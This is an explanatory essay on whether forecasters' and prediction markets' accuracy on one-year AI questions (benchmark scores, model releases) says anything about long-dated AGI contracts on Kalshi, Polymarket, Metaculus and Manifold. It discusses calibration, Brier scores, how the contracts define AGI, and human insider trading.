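# Does accuracy on short-range AI questions carry over to long-dated AGI contracts?

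## What would it mean for short-range accuracy to carry over?

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. On a forecasting platform, users instead enter probabilities, which the site scores once the outcome is known. Both now carry many questions about artificial intelligence (AI). Some resolve within about a year, such as what top score any AI model will reach on a benchmark (a standard test of ability) or when a company will release its next model. Others are about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, and these can stay open for decades. AGI has no single definition, but most versions describe a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

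Anyone can check the record on the one-year questions, but there is very little record on the AGI questions because most of their deadlines lie ahead. People still quote the AGI prices. Around the end of 2025, for example, Rocket Drew presented them in The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI* as possible clues to what people who follow AI closely expect. Whether this use is justified depends on carry-over, the extent to which accuracy at a short horizon is evidence of accuracy at a long one. The horizon is the time between a forecast or trade and when the question resolves.

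### How a price becomes a probability

The basic contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. On Kalshi, the first federally licensed prediction market in the United States, two people take opposite sides of each trade and together put up the $1. In the example in Kalshi's *How are prices calculated?*, Yes costs 60 cents and No costs 40. Whoever is right collects the $1, so the Yes buyer stands to gain 40 cents and the No buyer 60. Traders may sell a position at any time before the event, according to *Start trading Prediction Markets*, a guide from CME Group, a large derivatives exchange. A trader can therefore profit from a contract that runs to 2030 by selling it next week at a higher price.

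In practice a contract has two prices, one for buying Yes and one for selling it. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes a Kalshi contract on whether US consumer prices would rise by more than 0.3% in April 2025. Six days before the figures came out, a buyer could get Yes for 32 cents or No for 72. Buying No at 72 amounts to selling Yes at 28, so the market's estimate lay between 28% and 32%. The single percentage on the site was the price of the last trade. The gap can be far wider on a contract with few traders.

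The case for reading the price as a probability starts from what each trader expects to gain. Suppose a contract pays $1, with Yes at 60 cents and No at 40. A trader who puts the chance at 70% expects to gain 10 cents on average by buying Yes, while one who puts it at 50% expects the same gain from buying No. Their buying moves the price until the money on the two sides balances.

The balancing point can differ from the average opinion, however. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2004) analyzed traders who care only about expected profit and stake all they have. If their budgets are unrelated to their opinions, a price of 60 cents means that 60% of the money belongs to people who put the chance above 60%, and the other 40% to people who put it below. The average belief could then be as low as about 36%, if the optimists are barely above 60% and the pessimists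 are near zero, or as high as about 84%, if the optimists are certain and the pessimists are just under 60%. In general, a price *p* is compatible with any average belief between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*².

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, answered that this range is much wider than one should expect from more cautious traders. They showed that for a broad class of models, the price stays close to the traders' average belief. It matches the average exactly if beliefs are spread symmetrically and traders value equal percentage gains in wealth equally. This makes the usual reading of prices defensible, but the average belief may still be wrong, and only outcomes can show whether it is.

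### Scoring a set of forecasts

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If 100 contracts traded at 70 cents and about 70 of the events happened, the prices were well calibrated. If 85 happened, the prices were too close to 50%, and if only 55 happened, they were too extreme.

A market can be well calibrated on one subject and poorly calibrated on another. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with outcomes across 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, events priced at 75 cents happened about 89% of the time for political contracts and about 69% for weather contracts. Anyone who extends a market's calibration on one class of questions to AGI therefore needs a reason to think AGI belongs in that class. None of Le's six Kalshi categories is AI.

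The Brier score measures accuracy as the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens, 30% to one that does not, and 60% to another that does not. The squared differences are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, and their mean is about 0.16. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

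Two forecasters can be equally well calibrated and have very different Brier scores. If 40% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who answers 40% every time has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. A forecaster who sorts the events into likely and unlikely, answers 90% or 10%, and is right nine times in ten in both groups also has perfect calibration, but a score of 0.09. The Brier score also depends on how difficult the questions are. Everyone scores well on a set of near-certainties, so comparing scores on one-year questions with scores on ten-year questions about different subjects can mislead.

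Both measures need many resolved questions, but there are few about AGI, which will arrive at most once. If a contract trades at 70 cents and the event happens, the Brier score for that price is 0.09, but a true chance of 40% or 95% would also be consistent with the outcome. Adding AGI contracts with different deadlines does not help much, because one surprise about the pace of AI would make all of them wrong. The argument therefore has to rely on evidence from other questions.

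### One-year questions and AGI contracts

A typical short-range AI question on Metaculus, a forecasting platform where users earn points rather than money, is what the highest score by any system on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, will be before 2027. Real-money exchanges take bets on model releases, and bets on one OpenAI release totaled nearly $10 million, according to The Information.

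Forecasts about AGI can take far longer to check than short-range ones, even when the same people make both. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel gave forecasts in April and May 2026 on a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long the software tasks that a model can complete with 80% success would take a human expert. The median expert expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The panel could start checking that forecast within days, because on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR put a new Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert also saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected that to happen in 2050, so this forecast may take a quarter of a century to check.

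Long-dated AGI contracts differ by platform. Kalshi sells them as ladders, sets of contracts on one event with successive deadlines. *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page in the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare, shows a ladder with contracts that pay if OpenAI announces before 2027, 2028 or 2030 that it has attained AGI. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* shows another, which accepts an announcement by any company and whose last contract requires one before 1 January 2031. On Polymarket, The Information found a contract on whether OpenAI would announce AGI within the following year, which is a short-range question even though it is about AGI.

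The known real-money contracts on AGI thus extend only to about 2031. Kalshi lists longer-dated contracts on other subjects. For example, *kalshi scraper*, a data set of its markets, includes one on whether Elon Musk will visit Mars before August 2099.

Most questions that span decades are on sites where nobody bets real money. Two are on Manifold, which uses play money. *AGI When?* covers the years to 2050 and resolves to the year in which an AI system can pass a demanding Turing test, where judges try to tell machine from human in conversation. *When will the first general AI system be devised* covers the years to 2100 and copies a Metaculus question of the same name (2020), which stays open until December 2199. Metaculus users enter a probability distribution over dates instead of trading at a price. Early in 2025, their combined forecast for this question had a median in 2030, with a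 quarter of the probability after 2038. A companion Metaculus question with a lower bar, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), had answers from about 1,700 people by October 2025.

An "AGI price" can therefore mean a cash contract about the next few years or an unpaid estimate about the rest of the century, and objections to one may not apply to the other. A trader on Kalshi ties up money, while a forecaster on Metaculus ties up none but can earn only points for careful work on a question that may not resolve while anyone who answered it is alive.

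### Three meanings of carry-over

When people say that a good short-range record supports an AGI forecast, they may mean any of three things.

Carrying over may mean that a person who forecasts well at short range also forecasts well at long range. The direct test would compare the same people's scores on one-year and, for example, ten-year questions. Most of the available evidence is instead about superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites work by Mellers and colleagues that found their accuracy persisted across several years of geopolitical forecasting. But someone who answers short-range questions well in one year and again three years later has shown lasting skill only at short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* likewise describes the superforecasters'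 record as one of accuracy over short horizons.

Or they may mean that a market that is calibrated at short range stays calibrated at long range. The relevant evidence is prices at different times before resolution, regardless of who set them. Much of the favorable evidence on Kalshi's calibration comes from shortly before resolution. Bürgi and colleagues used prices from the last ten days before a market closed, and the most common market duration in their data was only 24 hours.

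Finally, short-range results might show whose view of AGI to believe. Experts disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, and it would be useful to settle the matter by checking who has forecast best so far. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 169 experts and superforecasters short-, medium- and long-run questions. One aim, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, was to find out whether short-term accuracy is associated with particular beliefs about long-term risk.

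None of these claims guarantees the others. Suppose ten excellent forecasters agree that a contract on AGI before 2031 is worth 30 cents while it trades at 45. If none of them wants to lock up money for four years, the price is still wrong even though their skill is intact. Or suppose good and bad forecasters hold the same range of opinions about AGI. Skill may still persist, but a good record doesn't help anyone choose among those opinions.

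Short-range accuracy could also carry over only partially. Prices that err in a known direction are still useful because readers can correct for the error. In the Kalshi data, buyers of contracts that cost less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, so a reader should take an 8-cent price there to mean a chance well below 8%. Prices of long-dated AGI contracts would still be informative if their errors were as regular as that, but they would be much less useful if the size and direction of the errors were unknown.

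### The argument against carry-over, and the argument for it

The argument against runs as follows.

1. The traders who keep one-year AI prices accurate are largely not the people who trade long-dated AGI contracts.
2. A position in a long-dated contract ties up money for years, so a trader who notices a wrong price may gain too little from correcting it.
3. Part of the accuracy on one-year questions comes from people with inside information, and nobody has inside information about an event many years away.
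4. Forecasters on one-year questions soon learn how they did and can adjust, whereas an AGI contract teaches them nothing until it resolves.
5. AGI contracts depend on differently worded events, such as a company's announcement, so skill at predicting benchmark scores may not apply.
6. Therefore a good record on short-range AI questions gives little reason to trust the price of a long-dated AGI contract.

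Each premise in this causal argument concerns a source of short-range accuracy that shrinks or disappears at long range. The most concrete source is inside information. The Information reported that companies were scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential knowledge, and the rules of the "any company" ladder bar anyone who holds such knowledge from trading. But an employee who knows next month's release date still doesn't know whether AGI will exist in 2030.

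Each premise can be true or false independently of the others, so someone defending AGI prices can't defeat the argument by refuting just one. But no single premise is enough to establish the conclusion. For example, a market that loses its insiders can stay accurate because of its other traders. The strength of the argument depends on how much each source contributes to short-range accuracy, which is an empirical question.

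The argument for carry-over starts from the idea that forecasting skill is general. Superforecasters earned their title mostly on geopolitics. If they stood out because of habits such as looking up how often similar things have happened and revising when news comes in, those habits should also work on other topics and over longer periods. Knowing next month's release calendar would then be a small part of what makes a forecaster good.

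Markets also reward people for correcting wrong prices. A trader who spots one can profit by selling once other traders agree, without waiting for AGI. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) argues that, in both theory and practice, markets become more accurate as more people bet. On this view, an AGI contract that looks unreliable today may only need more traders.

The reply most specific to AI is that both kinds of question depend on the same view of AI progress. Someone who expects fast progress will predict high benchmark scores for next year and an early date for AGI, so each year's results test the view behind the AGI forecast long before that forecast resolves. The 2026 panel loosely fits this pattern. The median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks in 2028 and AGI to arrive in 2047, while the median expert gave 2030 and 2050. Ladders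 also provide some direct feedback, since the rung for an OpenAI announcement before 2027 resolves three years earlier than the rung for one before 2030.

People disagree about what makes short-range forecasts accurate. If it is mostly general skill and a sound understanding of AI progress, accuracy should decline gradually over longer horizons, and people with good one-year records should lean the same way on AGI. If it is mostly leaks, quick payoffs and quick feedback, accuracy should drop steeply on questions that lack them, and good forecasters may disagree with one another about AGI in much the same ways as bad ones do.

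## Do AGI contracts ask about the same thing as one-year AI questions?

The fifth premise of the argument against carry-over concerns wording. A benchmark question is about a published number, while a long-dated AGI contract may depend on the exact words of a company's announcement or on whether a robot can assemble a model car.

### The terms of the contracts

Each contract in Kalshi's ladder on whether any company will achieve AGI pays if a company "officially announces" before the deadline that it has done so. Under the rules that Solflare reproduces, the announcement must "explicitly state" that the company has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Calling a system "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" is not enough. Nobody has to test the system. Many firms could make the claim, because any publicly traded company qualifies, and so does a private one if at least two of the news outlets on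 Kalshi's list have covered its profile or financing.

The separate ladder on OpenAI has much shorter terms. It pays if OpenAI announces "that they have attained AGI", and Solflare lists OpenAI as the only source for verifying the announcement. The terms don't define AGI or list phrases that would not count. The Polymarket contract that The Information described also depended on an announcement by OpenAI.

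The Metaculus question about the first general AI system instead lists four things that a single system, rather than a bundle of separate specialized programs, must be able to do. It must pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying hard to identify it as a machine. It must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car when given a suitable robot body and written instructions. It must average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many academic fields, and solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark on the first attempt.

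Even here, a company's statement may be enough to settle the question. The Metaculus terms accept a demonstration by the AI system, a "confident credible statement by its developers" that it could pass, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts he chooses.

The criteria also changed while the question was open. *Forecasting AGI* (Ånestrand, 2025) lists an MMLU requirement of at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average. By February 2026, Metaculus required only the 90% average. A system that averaged 92% but scored 70% in one subject would fail the older requirement but pass the newer one.

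Different definitions of AGI lead to quite different forecast dates. In mid-2026, the combined forecast on Metaculus had a median of September 2027 for a "weakly general" system and November 2030 for the full AGI question, which sets a higher bar. Surveys often use a still higher bar, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes HLMI as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

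A system might pass all four Metaculus tests and still fall well short of HLMI. Ånestrand warned that such a system might not be able to act independently enough to replace human workers. Traders in a tiny play-money Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put a 76% chance on the market's creator finding whatever settles the Metaculus question too narrow to call AGI.

### AGI without an announcement, and an announcement without AGI

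OpenAI came close to triggering the announcement contracts in September 2026. When it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it said the release marked the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Within days Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold.

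On a literal reading of the rules, Kalshi should not pay out on any of this. Saying that an era has begun is different from saying that OpenAI has attained AGI. Brockman presented his view as a personal one, and Huang was talking about another company's model. The opening of OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model "a new generation of intelligence" but does not call it AGI.

News reports disagreed about what OpenAI had claimed. 720 The Voice's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not confirmed that Astra was AGI. The Kagi News digest *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI had said Astra crossed the threshold for AGI, which the company defines as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Kalshi's any-company rules name about twenty sources for checking an announcement,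 including Reuters, Bloomberg News and the company itself. If those sources contradicted one another in the same way, Kalshi would have to decide what the company had meant. There appears to be no report that Kalshi paid out on the September statements or that traders formally disputed the outcome.

By at least one definition, AGI arrived that month without an announcement that met Kalshi's terms. The analyst firm Forrester had published a definition of AGI 13 months earlier, and its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concluded that Astra met it, at the lowest of four stages. If Forrester is right, people who bought Yes because they expected AGI soon were correct about AGI but still had no payout. A developer might also avoid calling a system AGI, for example out of fear that the word would bring new regulation.

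The reverse could happen just as easily. If OpenAI had added a sentence to its launch statement saying that it had achieved AGI, the contracts would have paid, even though the model would have been the same. The Metaculus question would still have required evidence, or at least a credible statement from OpenAI, that Astra could pass the four tests, including the one with the model car. Nobody could have proved OpenAI wrong, either. AGI Society found no generally accepted test for AGI and noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several of the abilities researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

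A contract that runs to 2031 also depends on how companies use the term "AGI" by then. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI was once a term for technical papers and that its meaning has since slipped. An announcement becomes more likely if companies keep lowering their standard for AGI, even if the technology doesn't change, and less likely if they drop the term as meaningless, however capable the systems are.

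Metaculus still had both of its general-AI questions open in mid-2026, so neither shows how a platform would settle one. The clearest dispute was on Manifold, over what the question meant. The creator of *Will we get AGI before 2026?* and several sister markets deleted their account, which left traders who had already bet to discuss what would count as AGI. One proposal was to copy the definition from *AGI When?*, Manifold's market on a demanding Turing test, although its criteria were marked as "still in draft form". Others preferred to ask whether an AI could take over the job of a remote worker. Nearly all the traders agreed that AGI would have to pass a long, adversarial Turing test, but they disagreed about whether passing one would be enough.

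### What a benchmark question specifies

A typical benchmark question has a number, a source and a date. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) named the competition's leaderboard and the column to read, and set forecasting to close on 3 November 2025. A set of 2026 questions on Manifold includes several on METR's estimates of how long a task AI can complete. They specify a number of hours, a source and a 50% success rate, which matters because METR also publishes estimates for 80%.

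A model can get two different scores on the same benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 62.7% on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games with the standard test software and 98.6% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one request to the next. A question on whether any model would exceed 90% could therefore resolve either way if it didn't specify the software. Adding one line to the question would fix this, and anyone could then look up the answer, whereas AGI questions have no agreed leaderboard to refer to.

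This precision limits what a question can be about. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* lists questions that important disagreements depend on, such as whether making models larger will lead all the way to AGI, and notes that some are far off, some are conditional and some are hard to resolve.

### From benchmark scores to AGI

Forecasters could predict every benchmark score correctly and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had a median AGI date of around 2031 when he discussed his differences with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. Erdil has argued that AGI is several decades away. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how informative they think benchmarks are about progress toward HLMI.

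Epoch AI's account of RE-Bench, a METR benchmark, shows why high scores might mean less than they seem to. RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making a piece of code run faster on a graphics chip. The tasks are tidy and give the model clear feedback, and few of them run in parallel. Real AI research involves millions of lines of code and lacks such clear feedback. A model could therefore beat the human baseline on RE-Bench without being able to do an AI researcher's job. ARC Prize likewise cautions that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a model is AGI.

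*AI 2027* predicts that AI systems will automate AI research and that this will cause a surge in their abilities. If so, the gap between benchmark tasks and real research might not last long, because systems that can do part of the research would help build the ones that can do the rest. Next year's benchmark scores can't show whether this will happen.

A correct one-year forecast can leave the odds on AGI timing unchanged. Suppose a trader is evenly split between a fast view, on which AGI comes within a few years of models mastering today's benchmarks, and a slow view, on which it takes decades more. Both views imply a 70% chance that the top score on some benchmark will exceed 80% next year. A result multiplies the odds between two views by the ratio of its probabilities under each. If the score does exceed 80%, that ratio is 70 to 70, or 1, so the trader should remain evenly split. More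 results of this kind would not change the odds either.

The two views are less distinct in practice. In the AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025, which Epoch AI helped analyze, people who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. Scores can therefore help settle the part of the disagreement about the speed of benchmark progress, but not the part that divides Lifland and Erdil.

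### One-year questions that are closer to AGI

Some one-year AI questions are about revenue or other effects outside the laboratory rather than benchmarks, and these are more likely to help distinguish the fast view from the slow one. Suppose the fast view implies a 60% chance that AI companies' revenue will pass a certain level next year, and the slow view implies 20%. If revenue does pass it, the odds on the fast view triple, and the trader who was evenly split between the two views should now put 75% on the fast one.

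Revenue is also closer to what HLMI means than benchmark scores are, because customers pay for systems they find useful, while a benchmark score can rise without anyone having a use for the model. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models have become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. Epoch AI thinks the survey results largely support him, except that revenue grew even faster than either group would have expected. Revenue is an imperfect guide too, since customers may be buying tools that help workers rather than replace them.

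But forecasters have a weaker record on these questions. The median respondent in the AI Digest survey was close on most of the benchmarks but expected only about half the revenue that the companies reached. These questions can also be harder to resolve. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk that its models could be used for persuasion, but the question was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category from its safety framework.

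### Is an announcement easier to predict than AGI?

Traders in an announcement contract need to judge whether a company will use certain words before a certain date, which depends on ordinary things such as its release plans, legal advice and desire for publicity. They can do this without knowing what AGI is. In a similar short-range question on Metaculus, 121 people forecast whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI. The question resolved No without any need to define AGI.

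People who are good at predicting when a company will release a model may also be good at predicting what the company will say about it. This considerably weakens the fifth premise for the Kalshi and Polymarket contracts. Their similarity to AGI itself matters less than their similarity to other questions about company behavior, many of which are short-range.

However, an accurate price for an announcement may be weak evidence about AGI itself, because a company could announce AGI whether or not it had arrived. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a company announces AGI by the deadline, and the probability of an announcement is 80% if AGI has arrived and 40% if it has not. If the chance of AGI is 10%, the contract is worth 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 44 cents. If the chance of AGI triples to 30%, the contract's value rises by only 8 cents, to 52 cents.

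To infer the chance of AGI from the price, a reader has to estimate how likely a premature claim is, and the result is sensitive to that estimate. At 52 cents, the implied chance of AGI is 30% if the probability of a premature claim is 40%, and 53% if it is 20%. The any-company ladder is especially hard to interpret this way, because a premature claim by any one of thousands of firms would make it pay.

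## How much short-range accuracy on AI questions comes from inside information?

Employees of an AI company can know its launch dates, the benchmark scores of its unreleased models and the wording of its next announcement before outside traders do. The third premise of the argument against carry-over is that markets on one-year AI questions owe part of their accuracy to such people, and that nobody has comparable knowledge of an event many years away. Testing this premise requires measuring how accurate the markets have been and then working out how much of that accuracy came from inside information rather than forecasting.

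### The record on AI questions

There appears to be no published study of how well calibrated AI markets are as a group, let alone at different times before resolution. In the large comparison of Kalshi and Polymarket, Le left out a catch-all class called "Other", which held 42.5% of Polymarket's markets, including its technology launches.

Individual prices show how quickly certainty falls as forecasts look further ahead. On 24 March 2026, PredictMarketCap's *The AI Race According to Prediction Markets* (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude a 97% chance of being the best AI model at that time and a 48% chance of being the best in December. Prices that PredictMarketCap collected for June gave Anthropic 55%. If these prices are calibrated, the expected Brier score is about 0.03 for the first and about 0.25 for the other two, which is no better than always answering 50%. Traders could arrive at the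 97% price without inside information or foresight, because anyone could look up which model was in first place.

The favorite has also changed often. When Kalshi opened a market in November 2024 on which AI model was best, traders broadly agreed on ChatGPT, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets*. By the end of 2025 they favored Google to lead in 2026, and by March 2026 they favored Anthropic.

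Some of these contracts are hard to score. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a study of betting with AI forecasts, dropped Kalshi's contract on the top AI model of April 2026 because the rule didn't name a leaderboard. The December 2026 contracts are clearer because they use the text leaderboard of Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. DeFi Rate warns that a model can lead another Arena category without winning the market.

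The exchanges' own accuracy figures can mislead. Polymarket has reported 90.4% accuracy one month before resolution, counting a price as correct if it was on the right side of 50%. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) point out in *Whether Is Not When* that 74% of the Yes/No markets Polymarket had settled by September 2026 resolved No. Someone who always answered No would therefore have been right about three times in four.

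The closest thing to a calibration figure for AI releases comes from Kalshi's contracts on single companies and people. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, compared about 15,500 of these "single-name" markets with about 463,000 markets on broad quantities such as inflation and stock indexes. Over the first 80% of each market's life, single-name Yes prices were 4.5 percentage points too high on average, while the broad markets were off by 0.2 points. A contract on OpenAI's next launch fits the definition of a single-name market, but so do contracts on which celebrities will attend the Super Bowl, so the error for AI alone could be larger or smaller.

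Metaculus has an older record that covers only AI. In 2023, it analyzed 64 resolved yes-or-no questions and found a Brier score of 0.207 for the community's combined forecast, averaged over the time each question was open. A second combined forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records and moves the result away from 50%, scored 0.182. Critics had called the community's performance "near chance" after finding a score of 0.237 on a subset of the questions. Metaculus replied that 0.207 on the full set was far better than chance, and said it suspected AI questions were harder than most. In its simulations, perfectly calibrated forecasts with the same probabilities scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

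The results were weaker in a prize tournament commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analyzed the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023 and found that the combined forecast narrowly beat chance. It underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than forecasts less than a year ahead. Prieto also summarizes a July 2021 analysis that found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did.

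An employee with inside information has less to gain on Metaculus than on an exchange, so leaks probably contributed little to these scores. The scores suggest that people without inside information can forecast AI somewhat better than chance. The good benchmark forecasts in the AI Digest survey also suggest this, since the survey had no market price for an insider to move.

### How a leak makes a price more accurate

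Suppose a contract on whether a company will release a model by 30 June trades at 30 cents, and an employee learns that the company has chosen 20 June. The employee buys all the Yes contracts on offer at 30 cents, then those at 31 and 35. Other traders notice the buying and either join in or withdraw their cheap offers. If the price reaches 85 cents and the launch goes ahead, the squared error falls from 0.49 to about 0.02.

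The buying made the price more accurate, since anyone who reads it at 85 cents has a better idea of what will happen in June than someone who read it at 30. But none of the buyers needed a view about how fast AI is improving. The employee only had to know a date, and the traders who followed only had to notice the buying.

Two Kalshi markets from February 2026 come close to a natural experiment. In one, traders bet on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl, and in the other, on whether the actor Mark Wahlberg would. Neither man went. Bezos's stepson had mentioned his family's plans at a fraternity event, and members of the fraternity bet on No. Bartlett and O'Hara report that the Bezos price fell to around 40 cents on 4 February, days before the game, while the Wahlberg price stayed near 77 cents until game day. At those prices, the squared errors were 0.16 for Bezos and 0.59 for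 Wahlberg. The Bezos market was more accurate because some of its traders had heard about his plans, not because they were better at predicting what celebrities would do.

The same effect can make a set of forecasts look much better. Suppose a market prices every question at 70% for the likelier side and is perfectly calibrated. It is right 70% of the time, with a squared error of 0.09, and wrong 30% of the time, with a squared error of 0.49, so its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Now suppose insiders push the prices on half the questions to 97% on the true side. The squared error on those questions is 0.03², or 0.0009, so the average over all the questions falls to about 0.105. The market is no better at forecasting the questions without a leak, where its score is still 0.21.

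A reader who saw only the average score of 0.105 could overestimate how well the traders would do on an AGI contract. Without leaks, a calibrated market would need to be about 88% sure of its answers to score that well, but these traders' unaided judgment is only good enough for 70%. A calibration chart wouldn't show the problem either, because events priced at 70% would still happen 70% of the time, and those priced at 97% would happen slightly more often than that.

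In this example, each additional 10% of questions with a leak lowers the score by about 0.02. If only one question in 20 had a leak, the score would be about 0.20, and the market's record would be a fair guide to the traders' own ability.

### Knowing the date

Most of what a company insider knows about a launch is when it will happen. Traders often already expect the launch itself. Fan and colleagues developed a way to separate knowledge of whether an event will happen from knowledge of when, using contracts on the same event with different deadlines. They treat the price of the contract with the last deadline as the chance that the event happens at all. Dividing the price of an earlier contract by that price gives the chance that the event happens by the earlier deadline, assuming it happens at all.

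They also split traders' profits into two parts. Let *p* be the price of the contract with the earlier deadline, π the price of the one with the last deadline, and *G* the ratio *p*/π. If the event happens before the earlier deadline, the buyer of the earlier contract makes a profit of 1 − *p*. Of that, *G*(1 − π) is for being right that the event would happen, and 1 − *G* is for being right about when.

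The American strike on Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how large the second part can be. A week earlier, a Polymarket contract on a strike by 28 February cost 20 cents, and one on a strike by 31 December cost 75, so the ratio *G* was about 0.27. Someone who bought the February contract at that price made 80 cents, about 7 from being right that there would be a strike and 73 from being right about the date. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) reports that six newly created accounts made about $1.2 million by buying this contract in the hours before the strike, at prices as low as 10 cents.

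Across 282 sets of geopolitical contracts, Fan and colleagues found that only about one-eighth of the information in prices concerned timing. If AI markets are similar, this is a weakness for AGI contracts, because much of the disagreement about AGI is over when it will arrive. AGI also has no scheduled date that an insider could supply, as they could for a company's planned launch.

### Cases at AI companies

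The clearest known case is at OpenAI, which told staff early in 2026 that it had fired an employee who "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to a Wired report in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not reveal the person's name or trades, so outsiders cannot tell which prices the employee moved, or by how much.

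Trading before the launch of OpenAI's web browser also looks suspicious. Ground News' *OpenAI Fires Employee for Insider Trading on Prediction Markets* reports that 13 new Polymarket accounts bet $309,486 in the 40 hours before the launch. It also mentions 77 suspicious positions since March 2023. Mitts and Ofir describe a trader who seemed to know about the browser in advance. Opening a new account shortly before a large bet is consistent with inside information but doesn't prove it.

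The known cases at Google involve more money. One trader made over $1 million by predicting the company's Year in Search rankings of the year's most popular searches. According to Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, the trader deposited $3 million on 3 December 2025, placed 23 bets and got 22 right. In May 2026, federal prosecutors charged a Google engineer with using the company's confidential data to make $1.2 million on Polymarket, according to headlines on Fortune's *Polymarket* page. Search rankings don't measure AI progress, but the case shows that staff at a leading AI developer had inside information and the opportunity to bet on it.

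A near-perfect record can be a sign of inside information. Kalshi found that a trader with "near-perfect" success on about $4,000 of bets about the YouTube star MrBeast was a video editor at his company (Pollard, 2026). On Brier scores alone, the editor would have looked like an exceptional forecaster, but those scores would be no reason to trust the editor's opinion of streaming in 2035.

### How common is informed trading?

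Mitts and Ofir looked for signs of informed trading in more than 93,000 Polymarket markets between February 2024 and February 2026. They scored each account-market pair on bet size relative to other traders' bets and the trader's own usual bets, profit, timing before the event, and how consistently the trader bet on one side. They flagged 210,718 pairs, which won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million in unusual profits.

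The win rate partly reflects how Mitts and Ofir chose the cases. Profit was one of the five signals, so lucky traders were more likely to be flagged than unlucky ones. Mitts and Ofir found the result far outside the range that chance would produce, but they acknowledge they cannot see what any trader knew. They also think $143 million is an underestimate, because the screen excluded positions under $500 and would miss insiders who kept their bets small. The total doesn't show how much accuracy insiders added, since a small bet can move the price a long way in a market with few traders.

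The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found that long shots won 52% of the time in military markets. In a calibrated market, long shots win about as rarely as their low prices imply. However, the study covers political and military markets, and government secrets may leak more or less often than an AI company's.

Kalshi's data allow a more direct comparison because they record which side started each trade. If traders are informed, heavy buying of Yes should push the price up and keep it there, and the market should then resolve Yes. Bartlett and O'Hara found both patterns in single-name markets. In broad markets, one-sided trading moved prices less, and its direction was unrelated to the outcome. Their measure cannot distinguish an employee using access to the company from an outsider who has done careful research.

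More informed trading did not produce better calibration. The single-name markets had the most informed trading of any category on Kalshi, yet their Yes prices were too high by 4.5 points on average. Bartlett and O'Hara attribute this to optimistic traders who overpay for Yes and whose money outweighs the insiders'. In the Bezos market, for example, the event didn't happen, but traders who took Yes offers bought 518,000 contracts at an average price of 19 cents, while those who took No offers bought 370,000.

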